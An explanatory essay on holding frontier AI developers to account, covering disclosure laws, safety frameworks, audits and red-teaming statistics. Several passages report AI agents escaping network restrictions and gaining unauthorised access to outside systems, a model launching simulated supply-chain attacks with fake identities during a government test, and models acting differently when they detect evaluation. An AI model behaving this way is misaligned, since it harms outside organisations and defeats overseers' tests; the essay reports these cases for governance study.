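# Public accountability of frontier AI developers: disclosure, audit and oversight

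## What it means to hold a frontier AI developer to account

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their public accountability depends on whether outsiders can learn what the developers know about their models' risks, check their claims, and make them answer for their decisions. The means include published documents, outside tests and audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections, and the powers of regulators, courts and company boards.

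### Frontier models and frontier developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. As the frontier advances, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models by their potential danger, as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

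Legislators have since used computing power as a proxy when defining frontier models. SB 53, a California law of September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training such a model. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models. A hospital that runs a chatbot on another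 firm's model is therefore not a frontier developer.

### Why the developer knows more

A developer has the training data, the results of its own tests, the versions of the model without safeguards and the logs of how staff and customers use it. Outsiders mostly have the released product and whatever the company has written about it. Developers also run highly capable models internally for engineering and AI research, and outsiders never see some of them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found it still unclear which facts about these models a company should disclose. Policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that assessments should use non-public information because public information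 can mislead and serious weaknesses may not show on the surface.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got past network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and testing. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A researcher without those transcripts could not have run that search or known there was anything to find.

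The same episode shows that developers do not know everything. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Thornton, Schuett and colleagues had already said in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, a 2023 submission to the US government, that AI companies had limited knowledge of what their systems could do and how far anyone could control them. Outsiders may therefore lack information either because the company has not disclosed it or because the company does not have it.

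### Accountability as a relation

Almost any organisation will call itself accountable. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability narrowly enough to test, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum may question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences.

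A forum can be a single person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The obligation can be informal, and an actor can take it on voluntarily. AI developers have volunteered for a good deal of outside scrutiny, and such arrangements can still count as accountability if the other elements of the relation are present.

Scholars have disputed whether consequences, the last part of the definition, belong in it. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who want at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it he sees only a non-committal handing over of information. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, forced resignations, vetoes and ruined reputations. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman or an audit office, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament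 to put pressure on the minister.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta. Under the 1215 charter, the English barons were to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of the twenty-five could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and the twenty-five could back the demand by force. Without the threat of force, the four barons would have had only a right to complain. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same distinction for AI companies. In their view, a written record of who approved a release makes a company answerable, but the company is accountable only if its explanation can lead to a correction, an institutional change or, where warranted, a sanction.

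Accountability is different from transparency, responsibility and trust. Suppose a company posts everything online, including its safety policy, every test result and the minutes of the meeting that approved its latest model. A biologist reads the files and notices that the company tested for help with biological weapons on a weaker version than the one it released. She writes to ask why, but the company doesn't have to reply and doesn't, and it keeps selling the model. The company is transparent. It is also responsible for the model, because it built it and has a duty to make it safe, and its staff may take that duty seriously. Customers may trust the company because it is so open. But nobody can require it to answer the biologist or impose consequences if its answer is bad. If newspapers reported her letter and sales fell, the company would suffer an informal consequence, but it still wouldn't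 owe anyone an explanation.

People confuse accountability with responsibility more often than with any other idea, and many languages use one word for both. Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, however, that Dutch separates *verantwoordelijkheid*, the responsibility one bears, from *verantwoording*, the account one gives. Unlike bearing a responsibility, giving an account requires a second party.

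Real developers publish far less than the invented one, but their publications raise a similar difficulty. Most have a safety framework, a policy stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that these frameworks are more useful to companies managing their own risks than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. The wording leaves the companies so much discretion that a regulator has little to verify.

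The first difficulty in applying Bovens's definition to AI is timing. Accountability in his sense looks backwards, with the actor explaining its conduct after the fact. That is of little use if a model might help someone cause mass casualties, or if anyone can copy it once it is out. But his account leaves some room for accountability beforehand. Actors who expect questions adjust their conduct in advance, and some parliaments make ministers justify their position before they go to Brussels to negotiate. A forum can likewise make a developer justify its decision to release a model, or to use it widely inside the company, before the developer acts on it.

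The other difficulty is identifying the actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or its chief, or each individual for their own part. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for every consequential decision at an AI company. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue instead that a single identifiable company is the wrong unit, because harm now arises along a chain from the model's developer through the firms that build on it to the users, and that each party should answer for its share. They are probably right about many everyday harms. But they also say that where the worst risks lie in the underlying models, licensing, certification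 and independent safety bodies matter more than audits of downstream firms, which puts the focus back on the frontier developer.

### Governance as an information problem

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper presented at a 2023 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues started from the claim that good governance is partly an information problem. With reliable information about models, users can choose between products and put pressure on developers, campaigners can argue for better policies, and legislators can write well-targeted rules. They considered such information far from sufficient for any of this but close to necessary, since nobody would expect a society to keep its aircraft or medicines safe without it.

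They wanted three kinds of information about a model. Capabilities are what the model can do, including what a malicious user could do with it. Controllability is how reliably it acts as its users or developers intend, which affects the risk of accidental harm. Impacts are its effects on the world, such as lost jobs or disinformation, which may justify adding safeguards or recalling the model.

Much of this has to come from the developer, which remains mainly responsible for safety. But policymakers should not rely on the developer alone, so the paper calls for "external scrutiny", the evaluation of a model by people the developer does not employ. This can be an audit, academic research or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm or reveal dangerous abilities.

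External scrutiny verifies what a developer claims and finds what the developer has missed. Anderljung and colleagues illustrate the need for verification with the tobacco industry, where companies had data showing that their products were harmful, hid the evidence and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years. They expect AI developers to face similar incentives when describing the risks of their own products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, uses the same case and adds that the suppression of independent research weakened state efforts to protect consumers and led to expensive lawsuits. The report also states that it is not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency.

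That caveat is fair, but the comparison does not need the motives to match. It shows that a company can withhold evidence for decades when no outsider has the right to see it. The AI case is harder in one respect, because outsiders cannot study a model that a company uses only internally, whereas epidemiologists could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission.

Tobacco companies knew their products were harmful, so their history has little bearing on finding what developers missed. AI developers can miss problems because users might ask a model a vast range of things, its inner workings are poorly understood, and a company's own staff have similar training and a shared interest. The paper adds that a developer may have reasons not to look for problems.

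### The ASPIRE requirements

Bad scrutiny can be worse than none because it falsely reassures people. Anderljung and colleagues therefore set out six requirements for scrutiny (ASPIRE): access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise.

Testers need **access** to more than the finished product. Someone who can only chat with it sees a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, and learns little about what the model could do if a user got round the refusals. One proposal would give testers the "base model" that lacks those safeguards, the ability to fine-tune (to train the model a little further and see what emerges), earlier versions, facts about the training data, and the other software around the model in the deployed product. Because wider access could lead to leaks or theft, and a leaked or stolen model cannot be recalled, testers would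 work through the developer's servers and never hold a copy. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it was still unsettled how much access is enough without too much risk of theft or misuse.

A **searching attitude** guards against tests that a developer can game. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only during regulators' tests, and an AI developer can likewise tune a model to a standard set of questions. Fixed tests also go out of date quickly and cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Scrutineers should behave more like scientists than like auditors with a checklist. This requires paying them to find faults and protecting them from lawsuits when they look in good faith.

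**Proportionality** means matching scrutiny to the model, because equal effort on everything would give a minor update more attention than it needs and a powerful new model too little. The paper cites aviation, where a changed version of an existing aircraft faces lighter certification than a new design. It also describes a circularity, since the right level of scrutiny depends on how capable a model is, which nobody knows until someone has tested it. Regulators would have to start from predictions based on earlier models and adjust the level of scrutiny as results come in.

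Independence guards against examiners who are too friendly to the developer. The paper's example is Enron's auditors, who failed to report its fraud. A developer can weaken the scrutiny if it picks and pays the examiners, limits their questions, controls their access or decides who sees their findings, so it has to give up some control over each of these.

External scrutiny needs enough **resources** to avoid being rushed. A rushed certification, meant to keep pace with a competitor's deliveries, contributed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX was a modified version of an older aircraft, which suggests that novelty is a risky guide to how much scrutiny a design needs. The paper recommends at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming before current frontier models are deployed, and more as the risks grow. It gives no calculation for this figure. The closest it comes to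 a basis is OpenAI's GPT-4, which went through six months of evaluation before its release in 2023. Evaluating new drugs and aircraft can take several years. Scrutineers also need money and computing power, and the paper says developers should supply enough of both.

**Expertise** matters because evaluators who cannot recognise a danger may declare a model safe when it is not. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen takes specialists in biological weapons, and perhaps only a few government bodies have them. No single team covers every field that a general-purpose model touches. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that the ability to run rigorous external evaluations was concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations.

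Under this plan, outsiders scrutinize a model throughout its life. During development, they can study smaller, similar models to predict what the large one will do, test the large one at intervals while it trains, and advise on whether to continue and how tightly to guard it against theft. Before deployment, they act as malicious users, attack the safeguards, and help decide whether and how to release the model. After deployment, they watch for undiscovered abilities, since users have often found new ones through clever prompting or by connecting a model to other software. The developer can then tighten the safeguards or, if it runs the model on its own servers, withdraw it. The plan treats public release as the main turning point, so it is poorly suited to a powerful model that the company uses internally for months without releasing it.

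### Who answers to whom

The six requirements cover the information, the questions and, to some extent, the judgement in Bovens's definition, but not the consequences. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their proposal. They note that scrutiny has an effect only if it changes important decisions, and that regulators and the public may need more ways to influence developers for that to happen. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that, in most AI companies in 2026, an outsider could ask, warn or publish, but could not stop anything.

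Legislators have begun to attach consequences to disclosure. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 called the bill a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency to secure safety and accountability. But the law provides civil penalties for violations and names an office that developers must report to. The table sets out the main mechanisms in Bovens's terms, using AGORA's text of the California rules.

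| Mechanism | Who must explain | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety documents | The developer | The public, with no particular forum unless a law names one | Criticism; civil penalties where a law requires the document |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | The developer | The testers and their readers | Repairs or a delayed release, if the developer agrees |
| Third-party audit | The developer | The auditor | An adverse finding, on which others must act |
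| Evaluators working inside the company | The developer's staff | The evaluators' own organisation | A warning or a critical publication |
| Licensing of auditors | The auditor | The licensing body | Loss of the licence |
| Incident reports | The developer | In California, the Office of Emergency Services | Civil penalties for failing to report |
| Employee disclosures | The developer, once an employee has reported | In California, the Attorney General, among others | Referral to the legislature, the governor or federal government |
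| Regulation and litigation | The developer | A regulator or a court | Fines, orders or damages |
| Board oversight | The executives | The board of directors | A blocked decision or dismissal |

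## What developers publish about safety, and what the law makes them publish

Frontier developers account for their safety practices mainly in documents that their own staff write. A company sets its policy in advance in a safety framework, reports on a single model at its release in a system card, and argues in a risk report that the combined danger from all its models is acceptable. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. As GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their frameworks then became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

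### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2024, a summit in Seoul produced a common template for such frameworks. Companies that signed the summit's commitments agreed to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, state what they would do if a model approached it, and publish how they were carrying this out. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares the resulting frameworks.

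OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff test a model and write a capability report on whether it has reached the High level or the more dangerous Critical level. A safeguards report then covers how harm could occur, which controls address each route, and how much risk remains. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide and may accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind adds alert thresholds, which prompt a closer look at a model that may be nearing a dangerous level. A model that reaches that level needs a safety case,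 which is a structured argument that the risk is tolerable.

A system card applies the framework to a particular model. Under OpenAI's framework, public disclosures should give the scope of the tests, the results in each tracked category, the reasons for release and, for a model beyond the High capability threshold, the safeguards. The company may redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. Samadi observes that a reader may see the conclusion without the evidence for it, but can at least ask for the capability report or the safeguards report by name. Another weakness is that the card usually comes out with the product, so outsiders who find a mistake in it can object only after the company has decided to release the model.

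A model that a company keeps for internal use may never get a system card. Anthropic's risk reports partly fill this gap because they cover every public model and certain internal ones. They appear every three to six months, and each must discuss how harm could occur, the test results, the safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify the risk. Company experts draft each report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the report relies mainly on a marginal risk argument (that the model adds little to dangers that exist anyway), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers what the company may redact and how it selects outside reviewers and gives them access.

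### What the three sets of rules require

California's SB 53 began to apply on 1 January 2026, the legal-news site Mondaq reported. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two laws are similar because New York amended its act to match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an earlier version identified large developers by computing power, and the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test.

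Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties bind them even if they don't sign. The table draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

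| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations | Models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Signatories with such models; small firms may report in less detail |
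| Framework | On the developer's website, with a yearly review | On the developer's website, with a yearly review | Full text to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
| Report on a model | Public, at or before release | Public, at or before release | Full text to the AI Office by release; a public summary where necessary |
| Models in internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months | Confidential summaries to a new state office, by default every three months | The framework must take them into account; the model report is due only before a market release |
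| Changes to the framework | Public, with reasons, within 30 days | Public, with reasons, within 30 days | To the AI Office within five business days, with a log of changes and reasons |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | For the AI Office's copy of the model report, national-security law only; the public summary may omit more |

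The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and could soon cover many more models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the Code's safety chapter. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that, by some estimates, hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urge the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures other than computing power.

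The two states only require frameworks to address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. A company can therefore comply without publishing anything about harms that accumulate across many individual users. The EU Code is broader, and its examples of risks for companies to consider include risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes.

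For each model, SB 53 requires a frontier developer below the revenue threshold to publish only its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The law doesn't require outside evaluators, so a large developer that used none can comply by reporting that. It can publish all of this in its system card.

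The European model report is much more detailed, but most of it goes to the regulator. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, or safer, the developer need not publish a summary. The AI Office can therefore hold much more information than anyone in California, but a member of the public in Europe has a weaker claim to see a report than a Californian does.

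New York's law goes further than California's in a few places. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, from danger thresholds to cybersecurity, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. California lets a developer set any reasonable timetable for the internal-use summaries, but in New York the state office has to agree to the timetable. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it in the statement.

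Both states require a developer that redacts a document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the redaction rules do not require it to show that text to anyone.

### How a self-written framework binds

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, or face civil penalties. The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but sets no standard for what it says about them, so the developer decides where a danger threshold lies and what happens when a model crosses it.

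This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will test every new model for at least four weeks, and another promises to seek outside expertise where appropriate. If both release a model after a week of in-house testing, the first has plainly broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. A lawyer would advise the first company to copy the second's wording. The assessment that found too much discretion in the frameworks for outsiders to verify them was made before SB 53 took effect, but the law does little to encourage more exact frameworks.

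The EU Code offers some protection against weak promises. A signatory's framework must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond what developers already accept as best practice. At least once a year after release, the company must assess whether the framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it, with reasons. The AI Office can therefore object to a weak framework even if the company has followed it fully. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives companies a template based mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53.

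A developer can also rewrite its framework. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but it needs no one's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. On its face, the text allows a developer to loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule the next day and publish the change four weeks later.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

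Anthropic's original policy matched levels of model ability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if progress outstripped safety procedures.

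Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own commitments and relies on the risk reports and a published roadmap of safety work. Samadi notes that Anthropic also acknowledges that it has become harder to rule out with confidence that a model has crossed some thresholds, and that the assessments can be more subjective than it would like.

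The competition argument has some merit, because if the most careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will lead development and the world may be no safer. But every developer in a race can make the same argument at any time, so a promise to pause that depends on what rivals do will fail in exactly the conditions that make a pause valuable.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy. The old text had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The insider concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy was "massive", and that the old text had clearly presented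 the policy as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and relying instead on arguments it finds reasonable. He still credited the company for saying so, because he thought breaking commitments openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently.

The insider is right about what the policy literally says, but that defends Anthropic only against the charge that it broke the policy. The pledge mattered to outsiders because it seemed to show what the company would do when stopping became expensive. If a company can withdraw a promise at that point, the promise is little more than evidence of its current intentions. Because Anthropic published the policy, critics could see the change and quote the old text against the new, but they could not require the company to restore it.

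SB 53 would not have prevented the change either. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework, but even if the same pledge had been in a framework published under the California law, the company could still have deleted it by publishing the new version with its reasons. Anthropic had released three more versions by 26 May. Its list of versions includes a marked-up comparison for each of those three, but only the new text for version 3.0, the largest rewrite.

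### Scoring the disclosures

Two regular indices compare companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gives each company one point for each of a hundred indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover what the company discloses about building a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

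Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had new indicators in 2025 and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could describe poor safeguards in full and score well. The top scorer, IBM, does not build frontier models.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which attempts to judge companies' conduct. The institute gathers public evidence and sends the companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, scored in the D range. No company scored above a D on "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds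 human abilities.

These grades depend on the panel's judgement and on what companies choose to tell it, and the publisher has its own position on how strict the rules should be. The grades also go out of date quickly. Less than three months after that edition, Anthropic replaced the policy on which the panel had partly based its grade. Both indices are useful for finding out which companies say nothing on a subject, but much less useful for checking whether the other companies' statements are true.

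### Reporting to government in confidence

A government could see some of the information that the public cannot. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society, with "differential disclosure" to protect commercially sensitive material. Under a voluntary scheme, reports that might damage a company's reputation could omit its name. Developers could pay a sum in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. Under a legal scheme, the state would protect companies from liability arising from what they report, punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, and pay for officials able to understand the reports. Auditors approved by the regulator could help detect false reports.

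Anonymous reports might reveal problems that companies would otherwise hide, and other developers could learn from them. But they do not improve accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum cannot question an unidentified company. There are also so few frontier developers that a technical description of a model might be enough to identify its maker.

The American laws adopt a small part of this idea. The confidential summaries on internal models are the only regular information that either state receives about models the public has never seen. The developer writes these summaries and does not have to submit the assessments behind them. Neither state's public-records law covers them. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's law expressly provides for sharing incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention these summaries. The EU Code goes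 much further, letting the AI Office obtain on request detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards, along with evidence of the key decisions in the company's risk management.

### Secrets and expert readers

People often argue that publication can never be enough, because some of the information is rightly secret and much of the rest means little to a lay reader. Secrecy is justified for certain facts. An account of a biological-weapons test that is detailed enough for a specialist to check could also help someone build a weapon, and a full list of a safeguard's weaknesses would show people how to get round it. These risks justify withholding such material from the public, but not from a regulator with secure premises.

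Both states also let companies withhold more than security requires. Companies may redact trade secrets, whose disclosure can cost them money without endangering anyone. Many important facts are hardly sensitive. A company could publish how many days the testers had, whether they tested the version that went on sale, and who approved the release without helping attackers. Stricter publication rules could therefore achieve much more than the current ones.

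The claim about expertise is weaker than it looks, because journalists, academics and bloggers read system cards on the public's behalf, as the response to Anthropic's revision showed. That case required only comparing two versions of a promise, which anyone can do, but far fewer people can tell whether a virology test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. Regulators are short of such people too. The EU Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with pay high enough to compete for technical experts. They warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

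Even if nothing were secret and every reader were an expert, there would be a more serious problem. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results, and a summary of careless testing can read just like a summary of careful testing. Of the three sets of rules, the EU's addresses this best, through random samples of test records, but five samples can easily miss a fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of a test's records, the chance that all five miss it is about (1 − *p*)^5. They would miss a fault in half the records only 3% of the time, but a fault in one record in ten 59% of the time. The AI Office may ask for more samples, but they will still come from tests that the developer designed, so someone else has to test the model to find dangers the developer never tested for.

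## What a red-teaming report can and cannot show

Red-teaming is the usual way to look for dangers that routine tests miss. The US military was using the term by the 1960s for teams that played the Soviet Union. In AI, a red team plays the attacker against a model. It may consist of company staff, outside specialists, paid crowdworkers or other AI models.

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions, which makes it good for comparing them. A red team can adapt as it works, dropping approaches that fail and pursuing those that look promising. It can also attack a whole product, including the software around the model, as Microsoft's testers describe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Neither method is an audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* defines as checking a company's claims and practices against standards with the help of non-public information.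 *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats an older warning from security research that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about weaknesses. That seems plausible, since engineers may be less willing to reveal weaknesses to an inspector than to a colleague.

A red-teaming report is more informative when the red team succeeds than when it fails. Getting a model to give dangerous help even once proves that it can, with no need for statistics. If the team fails, the model may be safe or the team may not have been good enough, and the reader needs a lot of detail to judge which.

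### From the choice of threat to the published sentence

One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how many decisions go into a published result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, designed it to find out whether Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Models had recently carried out such attacks on real open-source projects.

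AISI chose this threat itself, but when a developer commissions a test, the developer can choose the threat. Feffer and colleagues looked at six early red-teaming exercises, on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that broad aims like "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Some testers with little time kept returning to the subjects where harmful output was easiest to get. The final report shows which threats were tested, but rarely which were considered and dropped.

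OpenAI decided what access to give. In its account of AISI's test, it does not say how long AISI had. It says that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version. For two of those days, Apollo could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A reader can't see what changed between that version and the one that went on sale.

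AISI then had to create conditions in which the behaviour might appear, so it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Everything was simulated, and other language models generated the outside world's responses. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate of attacks fell thirtyfold, to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The card doesn't include the wording of either set of instructions.

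Tests of ability have a similar problem. Poor prompts or missing tools can make a model look less capable than it is, and a company that hopes for a low score has little reason to keep trying for a higher one.

The number of runs was large for both versions, but the card does not give how many different challenges they covered. Repeating one challenge five hundred times would reveal much less about Astra than running five hundred different challenges once each.

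The results also depend on what the scorers counted as a failure, and the card does not give their rule. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), and sometimes it went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). One scorer might treat the request as a sign of caution, while another might count only what the model did next.

Finally, OpenAI alone judged what the findings meant for the release. One of the seven safety points in the overview at the top of the card is that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI bases this on its own tests. The overview doesn't mention AISI's result, which appears much further down, in a sentence that gives the 2 runs in 500 first and the 60 in 499 in brackets. The card gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, so readers can't use AISI's result to check the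 comparison in the overview.

OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing both the result and AISI's warning that its tests covered only a small range of bad behaviour. Anyone who reads the whole card will learn of a serious fault in the product.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and none succeeds. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)^300. This is the same calculation as for the EU's five sample records, with more trials.

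A clean result is usually expressed as a 95% upper bound, the failure rate at which such a result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. For *n* trials, the bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, which would mean 100,000 failures over 10 million comparable uses. The true number might be zero, but 300 clean trials can't distinguish between the two. Lowering the bound to 100 failures in 10 million uses would take 300,000 clean trials. A company can run that many automatically, but no panel of virologists could run them by hand.

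Even the 1% figure depends on the trials being independent. If the testers reworded each of ten ideas thirty times, they may have learned little more than they would have from ten trials, and the upper bound for ten clean trials is about 26%.

The failure rate in a red-teaming report predicts later failures only if future uses resemble the test, and attackers deliberately try things the testers didn't. If a model fails at random on 1% of attempts, someone who tries once will probably get nothing, but someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers do better than chance because they learn from unsuccessful attempts, and they can repeat and share a prompt that works. The average failure rate on the testers' prompts then doesn't show how often the model will fail for people who use that prompt.

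One measure in OpenAI's Astra card accounts for persistence by giving attackers a fixed number of attempts and passing the model only if it withholds unsafe help every time. This is better than an average, but it still relies on the test attackers being about as good as real ones.

### Models that behave differently under test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and unlike Volkswagen's cars, it can do so without being designed to. Testers call this evaluation awareness and usually look for it in the model's chain of thought.

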